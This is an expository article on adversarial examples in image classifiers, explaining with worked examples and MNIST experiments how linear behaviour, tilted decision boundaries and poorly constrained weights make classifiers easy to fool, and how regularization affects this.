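# Why linear models extrapolate badly away from training data, and how that makes decision boundaries easy to cross

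## Linear classifiers, decision boundaries and the two claims about them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. A linear classifier multiplies each number that describes the input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and picks a class according to the total. A neural network is, in large part, many such classifiers stacked in layers. In 2013 researchers discovered that a small, deliberate change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even though a person would judge the image as before. Such an image is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks have this weakness because they behave too much like linear models.

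The argument rests on two claims about linear models, one about inputs far from the training data and one about very small changes to an input. People often state them together, but evidence for one is not always evidence for the other.

### Scores, boundaries and confidence

To a classifier, an input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), its features. The features of a gray image are the brightnesses of its pixels, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them. A linear model has one weight per feature and a constant b, and its score is

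w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) score film reviews this way using six features. Two of these are the number of positive words, with weight 2.5, and the number of negative words, with weight −5. Their sample review has three positive words and two negative words. With the other four features and the constant included, its score is 0.833.

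A score can be any real number. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns it into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, 5 becomes 0.993, and the sample review's 0.833 becomes 0.70. The model predicts "positive" when the probability is above 0.5, which happens when the score is above 0. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. With more than two classes, the model computes one score for each, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

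The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another. For a linear model with two classes, this is the set where w·x + b = 0, which is a straight line for two features, a plane for three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane for more. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a network's boundary, which can bend, as the inputs at which the scores of two classes are equal.

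Suppose a machine sorts metal rods into long and short using two features, length and width, each measured in centimeters above or below the average. The long rods in the training data are 1 to 3 cm longer than average, and the short ones are 1 to 3 cm shorter. Every rod's width is within half a millimeter of the average. If we plot length on the horizontal axis and width on the vertical axis, to the same scale, the training examples fill two thin strips along the horizontal axis, one on each side of the center.

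A model with weights (1, 0) and constant 0 ignores width, and its boundary is the vertical line midway between the strips. With weights (1, 10), the boundary is an almost flat line through the center, falling one millimeter for each centimeter to the right. It still passes between the strips, because at the inner end of the right-hand strip it is 1 mm below the axis, and no rod in that strip is more than half a millimeter below the axis. Both models therefore classify every training rod correctly, and they would give the same answers on similar rods.

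The slope is how fast the score changes as the input moves in a given direction. In the second model it is 1 per centimeter of length and 10 per centimeter of width. These slopes are the same everywhere on the drawing, including the large areas where there has never been a rod.

### The size of a change

There are two usual ways to measure the size of a change. One is the largest change to any single feature. The other is the ordinary length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. If a rod's length and width both shrink by 0.2 cm, the first measure gives 0.2 cm and the second gives about 0.28 cm.

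With two features the difference is trivial. When all n features change by the same amount ε, the ordinary length of the change is ε√n, and √n is large for images. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of the change when every number moves by one gray level, which is one step on the 0 to 255 scale computers use to store brightness. With brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the largest change is about 0.004 and the ordinary length is 1.52.

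Goodfellow and colleagues measured the size of a change to an image by the largest change in any one pixel. They reasoned that 8-bit storage discards anything finer than one gray level, so a sensible classifier should not react to a change below that size, however many pixels it touches. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this measure reasonable but arbitrary, because it gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to the same change in every pixel. They use ordinary length instead. Under either measure, the most damaging change is aligned, meaning that every feature moves so as to push the score the same way. A cap on the largest change lets every feature move by the full allowance, while under a cap on ordinary length the most damaging change moves each feature in proportion to its weight.

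### Gradients, ReLU networks and RBF models

The gradient of a model's score at an input is the list of slopes there, one per feature. For a linear model, the gradient is w at every input, but a network's gradient varies from input to input. Multiplying each slope by the change in its feature and adding the results gives roughly how much the network's score will change. This prediction becomes exact as the change shrinks to zero. The network's linear range is the distance over which the prediction stays close to the actual change, and Szymkowiak and colleagues point out that most methods that depend on this range assume it is long enough without checking.

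Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z), meaning zero when their input z is negative and z otherwise. With a single feature x, the network max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) is flat up to x = 0, climbs with slope 1 until x = 1, and then falls with slope −1. Larger ReLU networks follow the same pattern in more dimensions. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for any fixed set of active units, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The input space divides into a finite number of flat-sided pieces, and inside each piece the network is exactly a linear model with its own weights.

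In a radial basis function (RBF) model, by contrast, each unit stores a point and responds according to the input's distance d from it, for instance by e^(−d²), which is 0.37 at distance 1, 0.02 at distance 2 and about 0.0001 at distance 3. Far from all the stored points, every class has a score near zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities, about a tenth each if there are ten. The drawback, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, is that a unit that responds only near one point does not generalize to inputs that look different. They also had trouble training deep models from such units.

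### The far claim and the near claim

The far claim is that a linear model's confidence keeps growing as an input moves away from the data. The score grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1, except when the input moves parallel to the boundary, which leaves both unchanged. For example, Jurafsky and Martin's review classifier gives a score above 250 to a text consisting of the word "great" repeated a hundred times. The model's confidence that this is a favorable review is within 10^-100 of 1. The text resembles no review in the training data, but the weighted sum does not measure that resemblance.

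The near claim is that a very small aligned change carries an ordinary input across the decision boundary. In the second model, a rod 2 cm longer than average and of average width scores 2 and is classified as long. If the rod is 2.5 mm narrower, its score falls to −0.5 and it is classified as short, though a person would still see a long, slightly thin rod. In the first model, the same rod has to lose 2 cm of length before its classification changes, and by then its length is only average. The second model is fragile because of one large weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a model with hundreds of features can be fragile without any large weight, because the effects of many tiny changes add up.

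Neither claim implies the other. The far claim is true of the first rod model, but the near claim is false. Its confidence keeps rising as rods get longer, yet no small change to a typical rod makes it misclassify that rod. Cutting off the second model's score at 1 and −1 gives the reverse case. The far claim is now false because the model's confidence can never exceed 0.73, but the cut-off doesn't move the boundary, so the model still misclassifies the shaved rod. Hein and colleagues, who study the far claim, describe adversarial examples as a "related but different problem". They also note that pixel values are confined between 0 and 1, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data, though small changes are still possible within that range.

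Still, the two claims are often presented as one. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a short article for general readers, Goodfellow wrote that linear models become too confident when they extrapolate far from the training data, and that this explains many of the mistakes on both adversarial examples and meaningless inputs. This seems odd at first, because an adversarial image is very close to a real image.

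A short step can take an input out of the data region, the part of input space that the training examples occupy, because the region is narrow in some directions. The shaved rod is only 2.5 mm away from an ordinary long rod, but it is five times further from the average width than any rod in the training data. Shaving moved it in an off-data direction, one in which the examples hardly vary. The model is extrapolating whenever an input is outside the data region, whether it is just past the edge or far away.

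Real images have many such directions. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report that 86 directions account for 90% of the variation in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 features each. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs with 3,072 features each, 98 directions do. They point out that a change at right angles to the data takes an image further from every real image, including those in the other class. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) says that the number of ways to build an adversarial example grows with the number of off-data directions.

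Tanay and Griffin argue that a model can have large weights in directions in which the data barely vary because little prevents it. A boundary can tilt along such a direction, as the second rod model's does, with almost no loss of accuracy. Melamed and colleagues add a reason based on how models are trained. The usual methods adjust each weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies. If every rod had exactly the average width, the width feature would always be zero, and its weight would keep the random value it had before training.

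Bad extrapolation only partly explains why decision boundaries are easy to cross. Where two classes lie close together, a small change to an input can cross the boundary without leaving the region of the training data.

### From rare pockets to too much linearity

Attacks on classifiers predate the discovery that neural networks are fragile. The timeline in Goodfellow's 2016 guest lecture at Berkeley, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, starts with a 2004 attack on a spam filter. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) recounts that the groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently showed this fragility in 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and for every image they tried, they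 found one that was hard to see. To explain how networks that did so well on new images could have an error so close to each one, they suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets". These pockets are so rare that a test set almost never contains a point from one, yet they are dense, "much like the rational numbers", so one is always close by. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not understand the matter deeply.

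Tanay and Griffin make the analogy concrete with a rule that sorts numbers into positive and negative but misclassifies every rational number and no irrational ones. A number picked at random from the number line is practically certain to be irrational, so the rule passes any random test, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. They object that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a rule. The only hint of a reason they found in the 2013 paper was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

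A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that linear behavior combined with many features is enough to produce adversarial examples. The 2013 experiments had already fooled plain linear classifiers, which have no nonlinearity. An adversarial example made for one network also often fools another with a different design or different training data, and it is hard to see why separate networks should have their pockets in the same places. If the direction of a change is what matters, then adversarial examples fill broad regions, and networks that have learned similar weights will share them. In *Adversarial Examples*, a lecture also from Berkeley, Levine considers whether overfitting, the memorizing of quirks in the training data, could be the cause. If it were, he would expect three things: different models would fail on different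 examples, simple models would escape, and boundaries near adversarial examples would be highly irregular. He judges that the evidence goes against all three.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. Paiton and colleagues measured the decision boundaries around real images and found them close by across large, continuous sets of directions. This does not establish that linearity is the explanation, and the boundaries they measured were curved, whereas a linear model's are always flat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list local linearity as one of several proposed mechanisms and still refer to the "mysterious origins" of adversarial examples.

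### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Proofs about linear models show what follows from linearity alone, and by themselves show nothing about networks. Experiments on linear classifiers can test whether training on real data produces harmful weights. Theorems about networks hold for every network that meets their conditions, but trained networks may not meet them. A theorem that confidence approaches 1 far enough out also doesn't show that any actual image is that far out.

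Some studies measure trained networks directly. Szymkowiak and colleagues, for example, compare a network's response to increasingly large input changes with the response its gradient predicts. This can show whether the network stays roughly linear over changes as large as those attackers make. A shorter linear range would weaken the linear explanation but not refute it, because a gradient can mispredict the size of the response and still point toward the decision boundary.

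The most direct way to test whether linearity makes networks fragile is to make them less linear and see whether they become harder to fool. But such a change usually also affects a network's accuracy and training, so it is hard to isolate the effect of linearity. Many observations also fit several rival explanations equally well. For example, the linear account and the pockets account both predict an error close to every image, so finding one there cannot decide between them. The linear account predicts more errors around it, in every nearby direction that still points broadly along the gradient, whereas the pockets account predicts mostly correct answers.

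## What can be proved about a linear model

### The most damaging change

If we add a change η to an input x, a linear model's score goes from w·x + b to w·x + b + w·η. The added term w·η does not depend on x, so the same change moves every input's score by the same amount.

Suppose that no feature may change by more than ε. Then the product wᵢηᵢ can be at most ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when ηᵢ is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The change that raises the score most is therefore η = ε·sign(w), and the gain is

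ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues write the gain as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. If ε and m stay fixed, the gain grows in proportion to n. They compare the effect to steganography, which hides a message inside an ordinary picture. The pattern is too faint to notice, but a linear model responds to it because it lines up with the weights, even when other patterns in the picture are much stronger.

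If the cap r is on the ordinary length of the change, the best change points along w and the gain is r|w|, where |w| = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) is the length of the list of weights. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove a matching result for linear regression, which uses a weighted sum to predict a number instead of a class. If the error on the unchanged input is e, the largest squared error an attacker can cause is exactly (|e| + r|w|)². If the cap is on the change to each feature, the sum of the absolute weights replaces |w|. For a given cap, the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error and the size of the weights.

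These gains also give the distance from an input to the decision boundary. The shortest change that brings the score to zero satisfies r|w| = |w·x + b|, so the distance is

|w·x + b| / |w|.

The rod model with weights (1, 10) has |w| = √101 ≈ 10.05, so a rod with a score of 2 is about 2 mm from the boundary, compared with 2 cm in the model that ignores width. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten would multiply every score by ten without moving the boundary. The model would become much more confident, but each rod would be just as close to the boundary as before, so confidence is a poor guide to distance. With more than two classes, the same formula gives the distance to the boundary between any two of them if we replace w and b with the differences between the two classes' weights and constants.

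The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies this recipe to any model that has a gradient. It starts from the loss J, the quantity that training tries to reduce, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. FGSM takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

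x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ).

For logistic regression, which applies the logistic function σ to a linear model's score, this is the most damaging change possible. Let s be the score, and let y be 1 or −1 according to the correct class. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), and its gradient with respect to the input is −y·σ(−ys)·w. Since σ(−ys) is always positive, the sign of the gradient is −y·sign(w) at every input.

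For a network, FGSM is only a first-order approximation, because the gradient can change during the step. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove that a gradient step crosses a ReLU network's boundary just as the linear formula predicts if the step stays inside the flat-sided region that contains the input. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the approximation to be good in practice. Designers choose units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and they tune networks with S-shaped units to stay mostly in the middle of the S, where the curve is almost straight.

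### A worked example

Take a model with 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and let every feature change by up to 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues used this ε against GoogLeNet, an image classifier, because it corresponds to one gray level on the scale of that network's inputs. The aligned change moves the score by

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.007 = 7.

The model assigns an input with a score of −3 a 5% probability of belonging to the positive class. After the change, its score is 4 and the probability is 98%. A change of 0.003 per feature, less than half a gray level, is enough to reach the boundary.

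Now suppose a coin toss decides the sign of each feature's change. The 10,000 contributions of 0.0007 mostly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of 0.0007 × √10,000 = 0.07, a hundredth of the aligned effect. To move the score by 3, a random change would need an effect 43 times the typical size, which in practice never happens.

An attacker can get some of the signs wrong and still succeed. If a fraction p of the signs are right, the score moves by 7(2p − 1), which is more than 3 once p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. A rough idea of the weights is therefore enough, so the same change also works on models with similar weights.

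The gap between random and aligned changes is a general property of linear classifiers. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) prove that the random noise a linear classifier withstands with high probability can be longer than the shortest change that flips its answer, by a factor proportional to √n. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is 388. This result uses Euclidean length. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends it to a family of other measures of length and finds that the factor usually stays of order √n.

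This explains how a classifier can withstand heavy noise and still fail under attack. The factor does not show that a classifier is fragile, because it compares two distances that may both be large.

### When the score grows as fast as the change

The worked example assumes a score of −3. Tanay and Griffin object that the dimension argument does not account for the size of the original score. The score w·x is also a sum of n terms. They argue that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as n grows, the score and the effect of the aligned change both grow in proportion to n, so the ratio between them stays fixed. They support this with an experiment on enlarged images of digits.

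Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to the numerator of that ratio. The denominator depends on how well the weights match the input.

Suppose the match is perfect, so that every feature has size s and pushes the score in the same direction. If each of the n weights has size m, the score is nms. The aligned change moves the score by nmε, so it crosses the boundary only if ε is larger than s. In this case Tanay and Griffin are right that adding features makes no difference.

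Suppose instead that the weights are nearly unrelated to the input. Some features raise the score, others lower it, and their contributions mostly cancel. If r is the typical size of a feature, the score is typically about mr√n, while the aligned change still moves it by nmε. An ε of about r/√n is now enough to reach the boundary, and this amount shrinks as features are added. The input has Euclidean length |x| = r√n, so the change has length about |x|/√n. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that a step of this relative size also suffices for many two-layer networks with random weights.

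In the worked example, the weights are unrelated to the features. If the features have a typical size of 0.5, perfectly matched weights would give a score of 500 or −500, while unrelated weights would give a score of around 5 or −5. The example's score of −3 is consistent with unrelated weights. If the score were −500, a push of 7 would not change the classification.

Some versions of the dimension argument omit this condition. Petersen and Zech show that for random weights and large n, the change needed in each feature is very likely to be much smaller than the length of the whole input. They conclude that the change is probably small if the input has a moderate length. But an image's length grows as √n when pixels of the same typical brightness are added, so their bound on the change per pixel stays at about the brightness of a pixel and cannot show that the change is small.

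Trained weights are not random, so they must match the input to some extent, but a classifier can be accurate even when the match is weak. Suppose the two classes have centers μ and −μ, and every feature has independent noise with standard deviation σ. If |μ| is 3σ, the best linear classifier is wrong on only about 0.13% of inputs, whatever the number of features. An average input is then 3σ from the boundary. With 10,000 features, the input is about 100σ long, nearly all of it noise, so a change 3% as long can flip the answer. If the difference between the classes is spread evenly across the features, each feature moves by 0.03σ, which is far less than the noise already in it.

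*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) analyzes this trade-off using the ratio |μ|/σ. A constant ratio is enough for accuracy, but a classifier needs a ratio that grows as √n to withstand changes whose length also grows as √n. In my example of two noisy classes, however, the change removes the evidence that separated them, so even an ideal classifier would alter its answer. For changes that leave this evidence almost intact, the paper shows that a constant ratio is enough, provided the weights point close enough to the ideal direction.

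The units of the features also matter. Ribeiro and Schön consider n features that each equal y/√n plus noise of variance 1/n, where y is the number to predict. Giving every feature a weight of 1/√n recovers y with an expected squared error of 1/n, which falls to zero as n grows. But the weights add up to √n, so an attacker who can change each feature by a fixed ε can cause an error that grows without limit as n increases.

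The growth occurs because the features shrink as n increases while ε stays fixed. If we multiply each feature by √n to keep its size constant, the weights become 1/n and sum to 1, so the aligned change moves the prediction by ε for every n. Ribeiro and Schön note that rescaling the inputs is equivalent to rescaling the attack.

Whether adding features makes a linear model more vulnerable to attack can depend on how we measure the size of the change to the input. Ribeiro and Schön simulated data in which a few hidden variables drive many noisy features, and fitted regressions with more features than training examples. As they added features, the error on unaltered inputs fell. The error under attack also fell when they capped the Euclidean length of the change, but it rose when they capped the change to each feature.

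### Classes with no adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also give a case in which a linear classifier with many features has no adversarial examples. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They used 5,000 images of each class to train a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose boundary is chosen to leave a wide gap on either side. It classified new images perfectly, and its weights were near zero on the left half and nearly equal on the right.

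The most damaging change to a black-sided image is to brighten its right half evenly. At the decision boundary, the right half is mid-gray, and a person would also place the image between the two classes. Brightening it further produces an ordinary white-sided image. Each of the 5,000 pixels on the right has to brighten by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 128 gray levels, before the classification changes.

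Tanay and Griffin concede that the example is very artificial, but it still refutes the claim that linear behavior in many dimensions always produces adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' formal argument supports the weaker claim that a linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough features.

A theorem in Petersen and Zech's book helps explain the difference. It compares the model with a second linear classifier representing a person's judgment. An adversarial example has to cross the model's boundary without crossing the person's. The theorem guarantees that one exists if the input is closer to the model's boundary than to the person's. One can also exist when the model's boundary is farther away, if the two weight vectors point in sufficiently different directions, because a step along the model's weights then moves the input only a little toward the person's boundary.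 For the half-black and half-white images, the two boundaries practically coincide, and neither condition holds. For the rod model with weights (1, 10), a typical long rod is 2 cm from the person's boundary and 2 mm from the model's, so the first condition holds.

### Slopes that the data leave undetermined

Most training methods are forms of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss. For logistic regression, the gradient from a single example x is (p − t)x, where p is the model's probability for the positive class and t is 1 if x belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. Every step is therefore a sum of multiples of the training examples, and the set of all such sums is called the span of the examples.

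Let u be a direction at right angles to every training example, so u·x = 0 for each one. No adjustment changes u·w, the slope in that direction, so it keeps its starting value, as the width weight would if every rod had exactly the average width. Petersen and Zech prove that, for linear regression with a small enough step size, gradient descent converges to the shortest of the weight vectors that best fit the data, plus the part of the starting weights at right angles to every training example.

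This also matters far from the training data. If an input moves far enough along u, the model assigns it to one class with confidence close to 1. The training examples have no influence on which class that is, because it depends only on the sign of a random starting value.

Leftover starting values can let small changes to an input near the data move its score. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, nearly all directions are at right angles to the examples, and the starting weights are random with a typical size of 0.01 (1/√n, a common choice). The absolute values of the leftover weights add up to about 80, so a change of 0.007 per feature can move the score by about 0.56. That is enough to flip an input close to the boundary but not one with a score of −3. The effect grows as √n, so it is larger for larger images.

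The problem disappears if the starting weights are zero, because the weights then never leave the span and the slope along u stays at zero. Weight decay, which adds a penalty λ|w|² to the loss, has the same result. Each training step multiplies the slope along u by 1 − 2hλ, where h is the step size, and the data do not affect this slope, so it shrinks toward zero. Petersen and Zech prove that, for regression with this penalty, gradient descent reaches the same weights from every starting point. Once these slopes are zero, an attacker gains nothing by moving an input at right angles to the data. Melamed and colleagues show that the undetermined slopes are harder to remove in two-layer networks.

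Directions in which the data vary slightly are a different matter. There the data do determine the slope, but poorly. In Ribeiro and Schön's analysis of regression, random errors in the training answers, with variance σ², add an error to each estimated slope. Along a direction in which the n training examples have variance v, the variance of that error is

σ²/(nv).

Halving the data's variance along a direction doubles the variance of the fitted slope in that direction. If the data doesn't vary along a direction, the shortest weight vector that best fits the data has a slope of exactly zero there, so a model can extrapolate worse along a direction with a little variation than along one with none.

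For example, suppose a regression predicts a rod's weight from its length and width, and both are spread evenly over their ranges in the training data. The variance of length is then about 5,200 times that of width, so the random error in the width slope is typically about 72 times as large as the error in the length slope.

Testing on ordinary rods would not reveal the large error in the width slope, because their widths differ so little that the slope hardly affects the predictions. In Ribeiro and Schön's formula for the test error, each direction adds roughly σ²/n, however much the data vary in it, as long as the new data vary in the same way as the training data. The error becomes visible only when someone changes a rod's width by more than widths vary in the data.

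Training is also slow in directions where the data varies little. In linear regression, gradient descent corrects a slope at a rate proportional to the data's variance in that direction, so for the rods it needs about 5,200 times as many steps to correct the width slope as the length slope. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) derives separate convergence rates for logistic regression in directions along the data and perpendicular to it. If training stops early, the model may therefore keep part of its random starting slope, even where longer training could have corrected it.

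### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin describe the same weakness geometrically. They start from the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average example is closer. Its weights point from one class average to the other. The deviation angle of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weights and that direction.

The angle determines how far the boundary is from the data on average. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that if the two classes have equally many examples and their averages are a distance D apart, the average distance to the boundary is

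½·D·cos θ,

where θ is the deviation angle and examples on the wrong side count as negative. The distance is greatest at θ = 0 and falls to zero as θ approaches a right angle. In the rod example, the class averages are 4 cm apart. Weights of (1, 10) have a deviation angle of about 84°, and the formula gives 2 mm, as before.

If the data have no variance in some direction, tilting the boundary in that direction by less than a right angle changes no classifications. Tanay and Griffin also work out a case with small variance, where the data follow a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° reclassifies only 0.2% of the data.

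If the class averages differ only in the high-variance direction, that tilt cuts the average distance to the boundary by a factor of about 6. Increasing the tilt to 99% of a right angle would cut that distance by a factor of about 63 and reclassify about 2% of the data.

Steeply tilted classifiers can be accurate, but this does not show that training finds them. Tanay and Griffin (2018) give a reason why it might, based on the length of the weight vector, |w|. A score equals |w| times the signed distance to the boundary. When |w| is small, the logistic loss is almost a straight line over the range of the scores, so reducing it amounts to increasing the average distance of all the examples, which favors the nearest centroid direction. When |w| is large, the loss comes almost entirely from misclassified examples. The boundary then tilts to classify them correctly, and examples already on the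 correct side do little to limit the tilt. Weight decay limits it by keeping |w| small.

The half-black and half-white images illustrate this. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of them with pure noise, so no classifier could get more than 97.5% right on new images. They trained two linear support vector machines on the same 10,000 features. The one allowed to make some training errors kept a deviation angle of about 3° and remained hard to fool. The other had to classify every training image correctly, which tilted its boundary to about 87° and reduced the average distance to the boundary to about a twentieth. The adversarial changes that fooled it were barely visible and looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks.

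This kind of overfitting requires some variation in the training data. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments on handwritten digits, the weights never tilted along directions in which the training images had zero variance. A tilt in those directions would have to come from the starting weights.

Removing the tilt does not always make a linear classifier robust. Fawzi and colleagues describe square images with n pixels that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that sums the pixels separates the classes perfectly, because the totals differ slightly. But it does not use the direction of the line, and its boundary is only a√n from each image. In a 100 by 100 pixel image with a = 0.001, changing every pixel by about a quarter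 of a gray level is enough to change the classification.

This classifier's deviation angle is zero because the class averages differ by the same amount in every pixel. Its weights also lie entirely within the span of the examples. Therefore, neither weight decay nor starting the weights at zero would help. Fawzi and colleagues prove that no other linear classifier that gets all the images right is more robust on average. For images of two by two pixels, they compare it with a quadratic classifier, which can also use products of pairs of pixels. An attacker has to visibly change the direction of the line to fool the quadratic classifier. They conclude that the linear classifier is fragile because it is not flexible enough for the task.

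## Experiments on linear classifiers

A linear classifier can be fragile or robust depending on its weights, so the proofs don't show whether one trained on real data will be fragile. Most of the experiments use MNIST's handwritten digits, because linear models classify them fairly well.

### Threes and sevens

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. When they used FGSM to change every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%. With the same size of change, a linear softmax classifier for all ten digits got 99.9% of the images wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

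Both classifiers did worse than random guessing, which is right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten. The change therefore pushed nearly every image to the wrong side of a boundary, rather than just hiding the digits. For the 3s and 7s, adding a single pattern to one class and subtracting it from the other was enough. With ten classes, a single pattern usually can't line up with every class's weights, but FGSM still succeeded almost every time.

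A change of 0.25 is about 64 gray levels, which is plainly visible, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues' theoretical argument concerned changes below one gray level. They defended the larger change by arguing that MNIST images are almost purely black and white, so each pixel records roughly "ink" or "no ink". A classifier should therefore cope when a pixel moves by a quarter of the range in either direction, and people can still read the changed digits easily.

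The defense is reasonable, because if an image is exactly black and white, rounding each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 undoes the whole change. A linear model cannot do this, because its score responds to a pixel at the same rate at every brightness. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point more generally, that a linear model's output can't stay constant around each training example and also differ between examples.

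Researchers disagree about what the damaging pattern looks like. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Tanay and Griffin reply that the weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, so the pattern has a meaning. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argue that the sign function hides this resemblance. Pixels near the edge of the image are nearly always blank and have weights close to zero, but FGSM still changes these pixels by the full 0.25, which surrounds the digit with noise.

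Galloway and colleagues also tried a change that followed the weights more closely than FGSM does. On one of their own classifiers, it caused an error rate of 58.9%, compared with 59.1% for FGSM, and distorted the images less. When they moved images along the weights, the average 3 became visible in pictures of 7s, and they judged some of the results ambiguous even to a person. Some of a classifier's errors at this size of change may therefore be on images whose class is unclear.

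### Enlarging the digits

Tanay and Griffin tested whether increasing the number of features alone makes linear classifiers more fragile. They enlarged the images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which raised the number of features from 784 to 40,000. They interpolated between the old pixels to fill in the new ones and added faint random noise to both versions. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% on each version.

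They then moved the test images along the weight vector until the classifier got 99% of them wrong. The change had a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is 6.7 times as long. The large images have 7.1 times as many pixels along each side. Dividing each length by the square root of the number of pixels gives the typical change per pixel, which is about 42 gray levels for the small images and 40 for the large ones. The adversarial digits look much the same at both sizes.

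This result refutes the simple claim that more pixels make a linear classifier more fragile, but enlarging the digits by interpolation nearly guarantees such a result. An interpolated pixel mostly repeats its neighbors, so the evidence for a 3 or a 7 grows with the number of pixels, and the score grows about as fast as the effect of the aligned change. The experiment doesn't show what happens with sharper photographs, whose extra pixels add fine detail that a classifier may put weight on.

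### How regularization changes the result

Regularization stops a model from fitting every quirk of its training data. Weight decay is one such method. A support vector machine has a related setting that determines how much training error it tolerates.

Tanay and Griffin trained the machine on 3s and 7s at seven values of this setting. At the most tolerant value, the boundary's deviation angle was about 4°. At the strictest, it was about 83°, which by their formula cuts the average distance to the boundary to about an eighth.

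Test error was lowest in the middle of the range. At the three strictest values, training error fell toward zero but test error rose. The weights began as the difference between the average digits, turned into other smooth patterns, and ended up looking like random noise. As the weights changed, the image changes that fooled the classifier became smaller and noisier.

The first part of the tilt made the classifier more accurate, so removing it would reduce accuracy. The rest only fitted chance patterns in the training set, and proper regularization can remove it without that loss.

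In their 2018 article, Tanay and Griffin repeated the exercise for every pair of digits, with 3,000 training images of each digit and 81 levels of regularization. Training error was lowest with weak regularization, average distance to the boundary was greatest with strong regularization, and test error was lowest somewhere in between. How far the boundary tilted depended on the pair, and they contrast 7s and 9s, which are hard to separate, with 0s and 1s, which are easy.

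Regularization can also fail completely if someone rescales the features first. A common preparation step divides each pixel by its standard deviation so that all pixels vary equally. A pixel near the edge of the image that hardly ever varies is then multiplied by a large number. A modest weight on the rescaled pixel has the same effect as an enormous weight on the original one, but weight decay penalizes it only as a modest weight.

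When Tanay and Griffin prepared the 3s and 7s this way, the test error fell to 1.2%, but the deviation angle rose to about 86°. An attacker could change the classification by altering pixels at the edge of the image, outside the digit.

A second preparation step, called whitening, had a more extreme effect. It rescales whole directions in the data instead of single pixels. Some directions should have had no variance, but rounding errors gave them a tiny amount, which whitening magnified until it dominated the weights. A change with a length of around 10^-18 was then enough to carry an image across the boundary. No image file could store such a small change, and random noise could now change the classifier's output as easily as an attack could. The classifier still misclassified only 1.5% of ordinary digits. As with the rods' widths, a test set drawn from the same source as the training data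 could not reveal the problem.

### Weight decay and adversarial training

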